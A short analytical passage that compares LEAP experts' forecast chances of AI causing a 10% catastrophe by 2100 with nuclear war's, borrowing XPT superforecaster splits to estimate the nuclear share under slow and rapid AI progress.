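LEAP had no separate question about nuclear war, but its figures limit how large that risk can be relative to AI's. With rapid progress, AI accounts for two-thirds of the risk of a 10% catastrophe. Even if nuclear war made up all the rest, AI would be twice as likely to cause one. An expert with these median views would therefore rank AI above nuclear war in that scenario, reversing the order in the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts.

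With slow progress, causes other than AI account for about 70% of the risk, so nuclear war could be a larger or smaller risk than AI. A figure from the XPT gives a rough idea of which is larger, though using it breaks the rule about using one source. The XPT's superforecasters attributed about 58% of the non-AI risk to nuclear weapons. If LEAP's experts divided their non-AI risk the same way, nuclear war would have a 2.7% chance of causing a 10% catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2% for AI. With rapid progress, the figures would be 2.9% for nuclear war and 10% for AI.
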